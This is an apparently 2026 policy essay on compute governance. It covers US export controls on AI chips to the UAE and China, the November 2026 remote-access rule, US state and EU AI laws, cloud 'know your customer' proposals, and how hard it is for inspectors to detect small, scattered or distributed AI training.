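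In February 2026 G42 announced that it intended to add an "assurance framework", which it said would verify where the chips are and who physically controls them, and continuously show how they are deployed and for what authorised purpose. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional committee that this was a voluntary pilot with cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reported that American policymakers would be able to see whether anyone was using G42's Emirati clusters improperly.

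This continuous monitoring would be a considerable improvement on periodic reports. So far, though, the descriptions are of a plan, and they come from the company and a supportive official. Alvarez & Marsal credits the framework with two successful AI models, JAIS 2 and Med42, but by its own references, they date from December 2025 and October 2023, before G42 announced the framework. A successful model is also not evidence that nobody misused the chips.

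Since July 2026, under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), exporters no longer need a licence to send advanced chips to G42 or its cloud division, Core42. The same applies to UAE government agencies and to eight American companies and their subsidiaries; the eight include Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. State-owned companies are not covered automatically. Anyone else in the UAE still needs a licence or has to ask to join the list of exempt recipients, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide on such a request.

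The unit is now the company instead of the shipment. The list's address column is blank for both Emirati companies, so the approval is not tied to a particular building. The approval also removes the licence to which BIS would normally attach security conditions. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, says the company will keep its controls, which grew out of an agreement between the two governments, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026).

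The approval of G42 and Core42 ends on 6 April 2027 unless they become American companies or BIS renews it. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that the rule does not define a US company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts don't know whether G42 would only have to incorporate in an American state or would have to sell a majority stake. A change of ownership would make it easier for American authorities to demand records, but it would not help an inspector find a chip.

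### Chips for China

In other cases, licences remain the main tool. Verdict's *US approves advanced AI chips export to Microsoft facility in UAE* reports that a 2024 US licence for a Microsoft-run site in the UAE restricted access by people from countries under a US arms embargo, particularly people with ties to China.

A rule from January 2026 combines several units in one licence. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), exporters can apply to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China and Macau. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse such applications, but now considers them case by case. The conditions apply to:

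- **Chip types.** Each chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.
- **Shipments.** An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications before every shipment. It can test a representative sample that it chooses itself.
- **National totals.** The combined TPP of a chip type sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received of the same type.
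- **Remote users.** The exporter must list the intended cloud customers with links to any of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia.
- **Weights.** A company that rents out the chips may not transfer weights trained on them to any end user missing from the licence, unless BIS agrees.

The laboratory test gives the best evidence, because it measures the chips themselves and the laboratory must have no financial stake in the sale. After export, the government relies more on statements from the exporter and the customer. BIS says it will routinely check relevant parts of these statements with whatever methods it considers appropriate. To enforce the condition on weights, BIS would need to link a weight file to the chips that produced it, but the rule does not require the training records that could establish this link.

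### Computing supplied to a customer

The newest American rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, treats the computing that a data centre supplies to certain customers as a separate unit. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the site provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

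The threshold equals about 760 H100s, less than 1% of the chips at a site with 100,000. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s take a little over a year to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer just below the threshold could therefore train a model with enough compute for the EU to presume systemic risk.

The rule counts linked data centres together if they share resources, balance work between them or copy data as a unified whole. This closes a loophole like the one left by the chemical convention's Schedule 3 threshold. It also matches how cloud companies operate more closely than a rule that counts buildings separately. But "linked" now depends on software as well as cables, so inspectors can't tell whether data centres are linked by looking at the site. Suppliers have to rely on the data centre for information about its customers, and if it refuses to provide any, the suppliers are presumed to know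 of a forbidden use.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to five countries where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil (Greenberg Traurig, *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report monthly. The rule is open for comment until 18 January 2027, so the details may change.

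The same rule formally ended the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), this removed both the export control on model weights and a programme for approving data centres in advance. The control on weights had exempted open models and any closed model less powerful than the best open ones, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* notes. The United States has therefore dropped two units an inspector might want, a large model's weights and an approved site, and added a customer's share of a site.

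Congress may add the individual chip to the units used in law. The Chip Security Act would have BIS require a way to track the location of exported advanced chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that a House committee has passed the act and that senators have included a version in their annual defence bill.

### Developers and models

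American state laws on frontier AI regulate developers. A company is easy to identify and fine, but its computing may be spread over dozens of rented sites. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, describe how they use outside assessors, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. SB 53 does not require them to hire an auditor. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028.

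An auditor could confirm, without counting chips, that a developer followed its own safety framework. Finding a secret training run would be much harder, because the auditor would need the invoices and job records of every cloud company the developer uses, and would still miss any supplier the developer left out.

The EU's powers apply to models. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The provider then has to give access through a programming interface or other technical means, and this access can include the source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

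The Act requires providers to document the computing used for training and the known or estimated energy consumption. An inspector could compare these figures with a data centre's records, but the Commission's powers concern the model and its provider. Nobody has to submit matching accounts for the site, so the Commission would have the provider's figures but no site accounts to check them against.

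A rule can also fail because nobody can identify the unit it applies to. On 12 June 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic, an American AI developer, to suspend two of its most capable models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Alvarez & Marsal, the company could not reliably determine the nationality of every API user. It therefore disabled both models for all customers the same day. By July it had begun to restore access for vetted users, and the order was before the courts.

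Two political commitments from 2026 are weaker than any of these laws. In September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a voluntary White House accord. It provides for internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The auditor would examine the company, as in Illinois, but no law would enforce the audit. Thirty countries and the EU have endorsed a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which takes the model as its unit, but an endorsement does not by itself give inspectors access to anything.

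### Where the rules leave gaps

The table shows the unit, the evidence and the checker for each of the main arrangements.

| Rule | Unit | Threshold | Evidence | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAUST's export licence | Part of a supercomputer | Individual licence | Screening of users and projects | KAUST, Alvarez & Marsal and BIS |
| UAE rule, July 2026 | Recipient company | Approval by name | The company's compliance record | BIS |
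| China rule, January 2026 | Chip type, shipment, national total, remote user and weights | TPP below 21,000 per chip; half of US shipments | Laboratory tests, sales data and certificates | American laboratory and BIS |
| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Computing supplied to a customer | 12 million TPP | Information about customers | Supplier and BIS |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Developer | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Published frameworks and incident reports | State authorities |
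| EU AI Act | Model | 10²⁵ FLOP for presumed systemic risk | Documents and access to the model | European Commission and its experts |
| White House accord | Company | Voluntary signature | Internal controls | External auditor |

None of these rules tracks a chip from the factory to its destruction. The export rules focus on the sale, and a buyer can resell chips afterwards. Alvarez & Marsal cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into mainland China by the end of 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Individual licences may require an inventory by serial number, but an inventory at one site won't show where chips missing from another site have gone.

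No rule in the table requires a site to account for all its computing. A developer may have to declare the operations used to train a released model, and a cloud company may have to know how much capacity it supplies to a Chinese customer, but neither has to reconcile its declared work with the capacity of its chips. Secret training on a company's own chips could therefore go unnoticed even if all its reports were accurate.

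Large clusters inside the United States are the most obvious omission, since the federal duty to report them ended when President Biden's executive order was revoked. An American company that installs 100,000 H100s in Malaysia has to report monthly, but no rule in the table requires it to report the same cluster in Texas.

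## What if the computing is rented and shared through software?

The American remote-access rule of November 2026 only works if someone knows who is using a data centre's chips. Cloud software makes that difficult to know. Customers can rent computing without knowing which machines they are using, and the operator can move their work between machines. An inspector can still count the chips, but linking them to a customer's project may require records from several companies.

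### Between the chip and the customer

A virtual machine is a simulated computer. A program called a hypervisor divides a physical server's processors, memory and AI chips among several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. A container packages a program with the files it needs and shares the operating system of the machine it runs on, so it uses fewer resources than a virtual machine and is easy to start elsewhere. A scheduler decides which machine runs each job. If a server fails, or a customer with higher priority needs it, the scheduler can move its job to other chips and restart it from the last saved copy.

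Several customers can use one server at the same time, which is called multi-tenancy. An operator can even split a single Nvidia H100 chip into as many as seven parts. Knowing a chip's serial number is therefore not enough to identify who is using it.

Sharing matters less for large training runs, which need whole servers for weeks. Developers usually reserve these servers, sometimes as "bare metal", meaning the provider runs none of its own software on them. The provider then has a clear record of who rented each server, but sees less of what happened on it.

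Resale adds companies to the chain. One may own the chips, another may run the cloud service, and a third may buy capacity in bulk and sell it in smaller amounts. Each has a contract with the next company but may know nothing about the one after that.

### One week in four sets of records

Suppose a start-up spends a week training a model on chips it rents from a reseller. The reseller buys from a cloud provider, which leases the chips from their owner. The start-up also uses a second, unrelated cloud to generate training data for the same model. The companies' records for the week might look like this (the figures are invented):

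| Company | What it recorded | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | 2,000 chips leased to one cloud provider | 336,000 |
| Cloud provider | 1,000 of those chips sold to one reseller | 168,000 |
| Reseller | 500 of those chips sold to the start-up | 84,000 |
| Start-up | 70,000 hours of jobs on the reseller's chips and 70,000 on the second cloud | 140,000 |

All four records are accurate, but they add up to 728,000 hours, more than five times what the project used. No supplier has the right figure either. The reseller's total includes 14,000 hours when the start-up's chips were idle or restarting, and it leaves out the second cloud. At 40% of peak speed, the whole project performed about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, half on each cloud.

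To reconstruct the project, a verifier would have to match the serial numbers in the lease with the provider's logs of which virtual machine ran on which chip, and then with the reseller's contracts. The start-up paid for 500 chips at a time, but if the scheduler moved its jobs, they may have run on 700 different chips during the week. If the provider deletes its logs after a month, nobody can match the project to its chips after that.

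A real chain of this kind ran through Indonesia. According to Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish article that relays findings by the Wall Street Journal, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips that it could not legally buy. It rented 32 racks of servers in a deal worth about $100 million, and the chips were bought only after the Indonesian operator had found its Chinese customer. Based on the per-rack figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the 32 racks have a total processing performance of about 83 million, nearly seven times the threshold in the November rule.

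### Cloud companies as record keepers

Regulators could ask cloud companies to help. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares these companies to banks, which must identify their customers and keep records to prevent money laundering, and to airlines, which check passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had already proposed "know your customer" checks for large buyers of computing.

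Under the 2024 proposal, cloud companies would protect models from theft, record how much computing each customer uses, verify customers' identities and some of their claims, and in some cases cut off customers who break the rules. For example, if a developer declared that a training run was below a legal threshold, its cloud provider could check the claim against the chip-hours it sold that developer. Cloud companies would also report to the authorities where the law requires it.

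The comparison with banks is weaker where the cloud company is not independent of its customer. Some leading AI developers run their own data centres, and others have close partnerships with a cloud company. Heim and colleagues want the rules to also cover internal use, so that a developer can't avoid them by claiming it has no customers. But a developer that runs its own data centres would be reporting on itself, so a verifier would need other evidence, such as a chip register and electricity bills, to check its records.

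The proposal covers companies that rent out hardware for customers to use as they like, but not services that offer ready-made models. Some of those services let customers fine-tune a model by uploading data. The customer never rents a chip, so the service's operator may have the only detailed record of the training.

### What can a provider see?

Billing records are the simplest evidence, and they give an upper limit on a customer's computing. The start-up's 84,000 H100-hours from the reseller could have produced at most 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If a rule applies only above 10²⁶ FLOP, the provider can show from the bill alone that almost every customer is under the threshold. For a closer estimate, it needs to know how busy the chips were, which it can measure if its own software runs on the server. On bare metal, it may have to rely on power and network readings.

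Confidential computing keeps data encrypted even in a chip's memory, so the provider can't see the customer's weights, code or training data. The provider still knows which machines it rented out, how much power they drew, and how much traffic crossed its network switches and when. Heim and colleagues say that providers currently can't verify what kind of data a customer trained on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the code and data. They hope confidential computing will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

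Providers should be able to tell training from inference in the clearest cases. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks, with far more traffic between servers than inference needs and regular pauses to save the model. A chatbot service exchanges data with users all day, with less traffic at night. Heim and colleagues conclude that providers could probably develop ways to recognise frontier training using data they already have. This is a judgement about feasibility, and they list making such methods hard to evade as an unsolved problem.

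Some ordinary work is hard to classify. Much of a reinforcement learning run, for example, consists of inference. A developer that uses a model to write training data is also doing inference, but there are no users, so activity doesn't drop at night. A customer who wants to disguise training can exchange gradients less often or add meaningless traffic.

Even a good classifier would produce many false alarms, because frontier training runs are rare. Suppose a cloud company hosts 10,000 large jobs a year, 20 of them frontier training runs, and its classifier is right 99% of the time for both kinds of job. It would flag nearly all 20, along with about 100 other jobs. That many false alarms is acceptable if the company responds to a flag by questioning the customer, but not if it automatically shuts the job down.

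### Many accounts, one project

A customer can avoid a per-account limit by splitting a project across accounts. If the threshold is *T* and the customer opens *n* accounts, each can stay just below *T* while the total approaches *n* × *T*. A provider can add up the accounts it knows belong to one customer, but the customer can also split the project across providers. With a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP per provider, a customer who uses 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at each of four providers reaches 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP without triggering a report.

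The four providers' chips don't have to work together. The customer can train a model at one provider for a few weeks, save it, copy it to the next and continue. The customer can also divide the work by task, generating data at one provider, training at a second and running experiments at a third.

The November rule closes part of this gap by adding up the computing that a data centre supplies to all restricted companies, so ten small Chinese customers count the same as one large one. It also counts linked data centres together. On a literal reading, however, it does not add up what one customer receives from unconnected sites. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s at each of ten such sites and stay below the threshold at each one. At 40% of peak speed, the 7,500 chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about 39 days, though using them all at once for one model would mean training across distant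 sites.

Operators have a reason to keep sites unconnected. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to check whether the rule would combine them, and to consider separating the computing for restricted customers from the rest. Separation may make a site's records clearer, but it could also split one customer's total across more units.

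Adding up reports can also overstate the total by counting the same computing twice. In the start-up's case, the cloud provider and the reseller would both report the same 84,000 hours, the provider as part of its sales to the reseller and the reseller as a sale to the start-up. Each block of rented computing would need its own identifier so that a regulator could recognise it in both reports.

### Who controls the customer?

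One way to add up accounts is to find out who ultimately owns or controls them. Under the November rule, the customer information a chip seller collects from a data centre should show whether companies based in Macau or an arms-embargoed country directly or indirectly own or control any customer. According to the National Law Review, this is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs.

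Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) distinguishes the customer who signs the contract from whoever ultimately benefits from the computing. The rule can also cover an independently owned company in Singapore that rents chips, trains a model for a Chinese client and hands over the weights. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to know who their customers' customers are, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to this information.

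Ownership checks also depend on honest documents. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to an earlier American proposal for identity checks, arguing that criminals can easily falsify or conceal their identities. This objection is strong for someone renting one server with a stolen credit card, but weaker for a buyer who needs thousands of chips for months, because negotiating a contract and paying millions of dollars leaves more evidence to check.

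### Adding up the reports

A regulator could instead collect reports from all providers and add them up by customer. To catch a customer who spreads a total of *T* evenly over *k* providers, the regulator needs each provider to report customers who use *T*/*k* or more. To find projects of 10²⁵ FLOP that use up to ten providers, it has to lower the reporting threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP.

A lower threshold applies to more customers. The table shows the cost of renting H100s for a run of each size, assuming each chip runs at 40% of peak speed and costs $2 an hour.

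| Threshold | H100-hours | Rent |
|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ FLOP | 700 | $1,400 |
| 10²³ FLOP | 69,000 | $140,000 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | $140 million |

Heim and colleagues expect their scheme to have a limited effect on competition, because it targets only large providers and customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars. That argument is reasonable for thresholds of 10²⁵ FLOP and above. But Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. At the lowest threshold, a provider would have to report a student project that cost $1,400, and regulators would hold records on a large part of the AI industry.

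Usage records are sensitive even when they contain no code or data. A sudden increase in a company's chip-hours may reveal that it is preparing a new model. If providers shared these records with each other to find customers who split their work, companies like Google and Microsoft would learn about the plans of rival AI developers. It would be safer for each provider to report only to the regulator, which could add up the totals and investigate the few customers above the limit. The checks would still be harder for small resellers to afford than for large cloud companies.

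A third possibility is to make the developer responsible for reporting the total. It would declare each project, list every provider it used and include any chips it owns. Providers' reports would be checked against this declaration, much as the buyer and the seller both confirm a sale in a chip register. A developer could still leave out a provider, but it would be caught if that provider reported the sale under the developer's real name. Using both reports seems better than relying on either alone, because developers know which jobs belong together and providers have less reason to hide a sale. The check fails if the omitted provider is in a country that doesn't require reports.

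### American rules on identity and remote access

The United States has proposed customer checks for cloud companies but has not adopted them. In January 2024 the Department of Commerce (2024) published a draft rule that would have required American providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when certain foreign customers trained large AI models that could be useful for malicious cyber activity. In *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), i2Coalition, a group that represents internet infrastructure companies, asked that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. That would cost little and protect privacy, but providers would then be passing on customers' claims without verifying them.

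Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers* lists the proposal as under consideration since the consultation closed in April 2024, and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* also records it as unfinished. The order behind the AI reports is no longer in force, but the identity checks are based on an earlier one, Executive Order 13984, so a later government could probably revive the checks without the reports.

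Remote access to exported chips is now much more strictly controlled. The November rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around shipment restrictions (BIS, 2026). It applies to operators as well as chip sellers. If an operator starts supplying restricted companies above the threshold, this counts as a new transfer of the chips and requires authorisation, even though the chips haven't moved. Data centres that already supply such companies have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to obtain a licence to continue.

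BIS also says that part of this was already illegal, because it reads a 2023 rule as requiring exporters to get a licence if a restricted company remotely used more than 50% of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legality of earlier deployments contestable. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia has told customers it will no longer sell to buyers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A percentage is a poor limit for a large site, since an operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 40,000 to Chinese companies and pass Nvidia's test while exceeding the new threshold more than fifty times over.

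The rule exempts data centres that supply computing to restricted companies only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that such a system must be designed and used exclusively to rank, filter or suggest content, and must not generate content. Chip-hours and network traffic would not reliably show whether a customer was training a recommender or a language model. An operator would have to inspect the customer's software or trust the customer's description of it.

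It is uncertain whether BIS has the legal power to do all this. It used to advise that supplying computing capacity was not an export, and cloud companies had based their compliance on that advice for nearly twenty years, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it clearer authority. The House took up the bill in January 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and passed it, but it had not become law when BIS issued its rule. WilmerHale therefore questions whether BIS can impose every part of the rule without a new statute. Even if Congress acts, definitions may cause problems. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate's version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

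The rule also leaves out data centres in the United States, because chips installed there haven't been exported. As written, it would let a Chinese company rent 1,000 H100s in Texas without a licence, even though someone would need to obtain one for the same rental in Malaysia. The unfinished 2024 proposal would at least have required the Texan provider to check who the customer was.

### Rules in other countries

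Heim and colleagues warn that AI developers may move to countries with weaker oversight unless many governments adopt similar rules. They also expect foreign governments to worry about a scheme run through American cloud companies, which hold data from many countries and sell to foreign public bodies.

Under the November rule, the Commerce Department is trying to solve this with pressure. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or by adding companies to its trade blacklist, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The same article reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. Those figures would help an inspector estimate how much computing a site can do and whether its chips are busy, but they would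 not identify the customers.

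## What if the machines are small, scattered or mobile?

Malaysia's planned figures on chip imports and power use will cover data centres its government already knows about. An owner who wants to avoid a rule might use buildings too small to attract attention, spread one project over many of them, or put the chips in something that moves. How much this matters depends on how small a site inspectors can find and how well small sites can work together.

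### How small a site can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared ways of finding facilities with 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents, and concluded that the evidence weakens sharply below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. A facility with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. In satellite images, data centres are distinguished from other buildings mainly by their cooling equipment.

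A 10-megawatt facility uses rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. The facility fits in about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 1-megawatt facility can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A 0.1-megawatt facility with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container cooled by ordinary air-conditioning units.

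| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling | What it looks like | Chance of detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Few other buildings | High |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | A much larger building's cooling on a small one | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket | Much lower |
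| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | Any medium-sized business | Very low |

The 10-megawatt cutoff rests largely on one small study. Joshua Clymer built a classifier to distinguish data centres from other buildings. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. With only four small sites, a classifier that could find half of all such sites would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single open-source analysis, and that more effort or an intelligence agency's methods might reveal smaller sites.

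Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data centre uses power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility can easily see a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have such loads too. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A load of 0.1 megawatts is typical of a medium-sized business, and the United States has millions of them. If a country had one million such customers and a test wrongly flagged 1% of them, inspectors would have to rule out 10,000 buildings.

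Rival states can monitor each other by satellite without consent. Aircraft can capture more detail but need access to the airspace. Power records require a cooperative utility and don't show sites that run on their own generators. Seismic sensors can detect the vibration of cooling equipment, even underground, but only if someone places them nearby, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

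All these estimates assume the owner isn't trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They say they haven't investigated concealment in much depth.

### What do the documents show?

Using sales records, building permits and company reports, Epoch AI traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, but its catalogue of data centres accounts for only 15%. Epoch looked only for large sites, so a fuller search would locate more. Even so, knowing who owns the chips is not the same as knowing where they are, since a company may openly own 200,000 chips without anyone outside knowing which buildings they are in.

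Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner to China as a whole. The rest belong to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the million or so chips that may stay untraced as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. If these chips were as fast as H100s, they could fill ten secret sites of 100,000 chips each or 10,000 containers of 100 each. Smaller sites also leave less evidence in documents, because they employ fewer people and attract less publicity.

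The best protection is therefore to prevent new chips from reaching hidden sites. If every new chip goes into a monitored facility, nothing replenishes hidden capacity, so inspectors need to search for it thoroughly only once, when the agreement starts. This argument covers specialised AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards, which gamers buy in large numbers and which can also train models.

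### How can distant sites train one model?

A container with 100 H100s would need about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty bans training. The concern is greater if many such containers can share the work.

Low-communication training lets groups of chips work alone for longer, instead of exchanging gradients after every step:

1. Each site starts with the same weights and its own share of the data.
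2. It trains its copy alone for a number of steps.
3. It sends the others a compressed summary of how its weights have changed.
4. All sites apply the average change and begin the next round with identical weights.

The copies diverge while they train separately, and averaging them wastes some of their progress. Longer gaps between exchanges reduce traffic but increase this waste. Adding more copies also increases it.

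The traffic can fall a great deal. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which each site worked alone for 30 steps, then sent only 64 of every 4,096 changes, in shortened form. This made each exchange about 146 times smaller than sending every change at 32-bit precision. If the same method worked for DeepSeek-R1, which nobody has shown publicly, it would cut the traffic from Sarbakysh and Moskvin's estimate of 10¹¹ bytes per second to about 6 × 10⁷.

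The gap between training and inference would thus shrink from five orders of magnitude to less than two. A cap of 10⁷ bytes per second, as in the earlier example, would make each exchange take half an hour instead of 37 hours. The chips would need only five minutes for the 30 steps between exchanges, so the cap would still slow training considerably, but it would no longer make training impractical.

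### The largest public runs

Participants trained Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion weights, over ordinary internet connections in return for rewards. Up to 20 contributed at a time, and at least 70 did over the whole run. They worked alone for 20 minutes, then spent an average of 70 seconds exchanging results. On standard tests, the model performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as much text. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and Lidin and colleagues note that differences in the training data make the comparison imprecise.

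A run by the company Pluralis Research used much weaker hardware. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion weights in 40 days. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run. The table compares these two runs with INTELLECT-1, an earlier project. The FLOP totals use the usual estimate of six FLOP per weight per token.

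| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Hardware | Reported efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100s in 14 groups | Chips computing 82.1% of the time |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 groups, each with at least 8 Nvidia B200s | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 machines, mostly with consumer cards | 63% of an H100 cluster's output per unit of computing power |

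The efficiency figures measure different things. The first two give the share of time the chips were not waiting for data, and leave out any progress lost to averaging. The Pluralis figure compares the text processed per unit of computing power with that of a central H100 cluster.

Lidin and colleagues called their training run the largest of its kind as of March 2026. 0G Labs (2026), a competitor, replied in a press release that it had trained a model with 107 billion weights in July 2025. It has since begun to repeat the training publicly, which should make the claim easier to check. A run's total computing depends equally on the number of weights and the amount of text, so the number of weights alone is a poor measure of its size.

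These runs are large enough to matter under the strictest proposals. Covenant-72B used about half the amount of computing at which the draft treaty bans training, and Pluralis-8B used more than twice the amount at which it requires approval. Both are still far smaller than frontier runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost 140 times as much as Covenant-72B. Anyone could have matched the computing used for Pluralis-8B on rented H100s in one place for about $36,000.

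The participants also made no effort to hide. Covenant's organisers recorded them on a public blockchain, and the participants exchanged results through a commercial storage service. Each Covenant group's eight B200s are about as fast as 18 H100s, so even one group would exceed the draft treaty's limit of 16. Although Pluralis let anyone take part, a central program admitted each machine and assigned its work. A regulator could easily have found the organisers of either run. The experiments show that scattered machines can train a useful model, but give little evidence that they could do it secretly.

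Pluralis-8B poses a problem for anyone who counts copies of weights. The organisers divided the model into seven stages, and each contributing machine held only one. An inspector who seized a participant's computer would find a fragment that wouldn't work by itself. The people who assemble or control the fragments would be a better target for a rule than the individual files.

Large developers have a legitimate reason to connect distant sites, since a single site may not have enough electricity. Epoch AI has described how 23 large data centres, linked by 4,800 km of fibre and using 10 gigawatts in total, could train a model together. Inspectors would easily find sites of that size, but they would have to reconcile one training run with 23 sets of site records. Nuclear inspectors do something similar when they match the material one balance area ships with what the next receives.

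### What would it cost to stay below the limit?

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examined whether a developer could break a limit on training by using only small sites. The paper, which MIRI published in May, simulates a developer with no more than 16 H100-equivalents at each site, ordinary household internet connections, and up to two years to finish. The estimated hardware cost rises steeply with the size of the run:

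- $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's ban
- $31 million for 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for systemic risk
- $3.8 billion for 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold for a frontier model

Rahman concludes that scattered hardware could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold while each site stayed below every proposed reporting limit. Such sites would still break the draft treaty's rule on clusters, but inspectors would have to discover that they were working together.

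Cost becomes a serious obstacle for the largest scattered training runs. A 10²⁵ FLOP run costs about three times as much on scattered hardware as in one cluster. At 10²⁶ FLOP, averaging so many copies of the model and squeezing it into small sites wastes most of the computing. A developer would pay $3.8 billion, plus the cost of thousands of sites and their staff, for a model only about as good as one from a well-designed central run with a fifth of the computing (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP). Rahman thinks this comparison is somewhat too pessimistic, because companies often choose to train smaller models for longer to make them cheaper to use.

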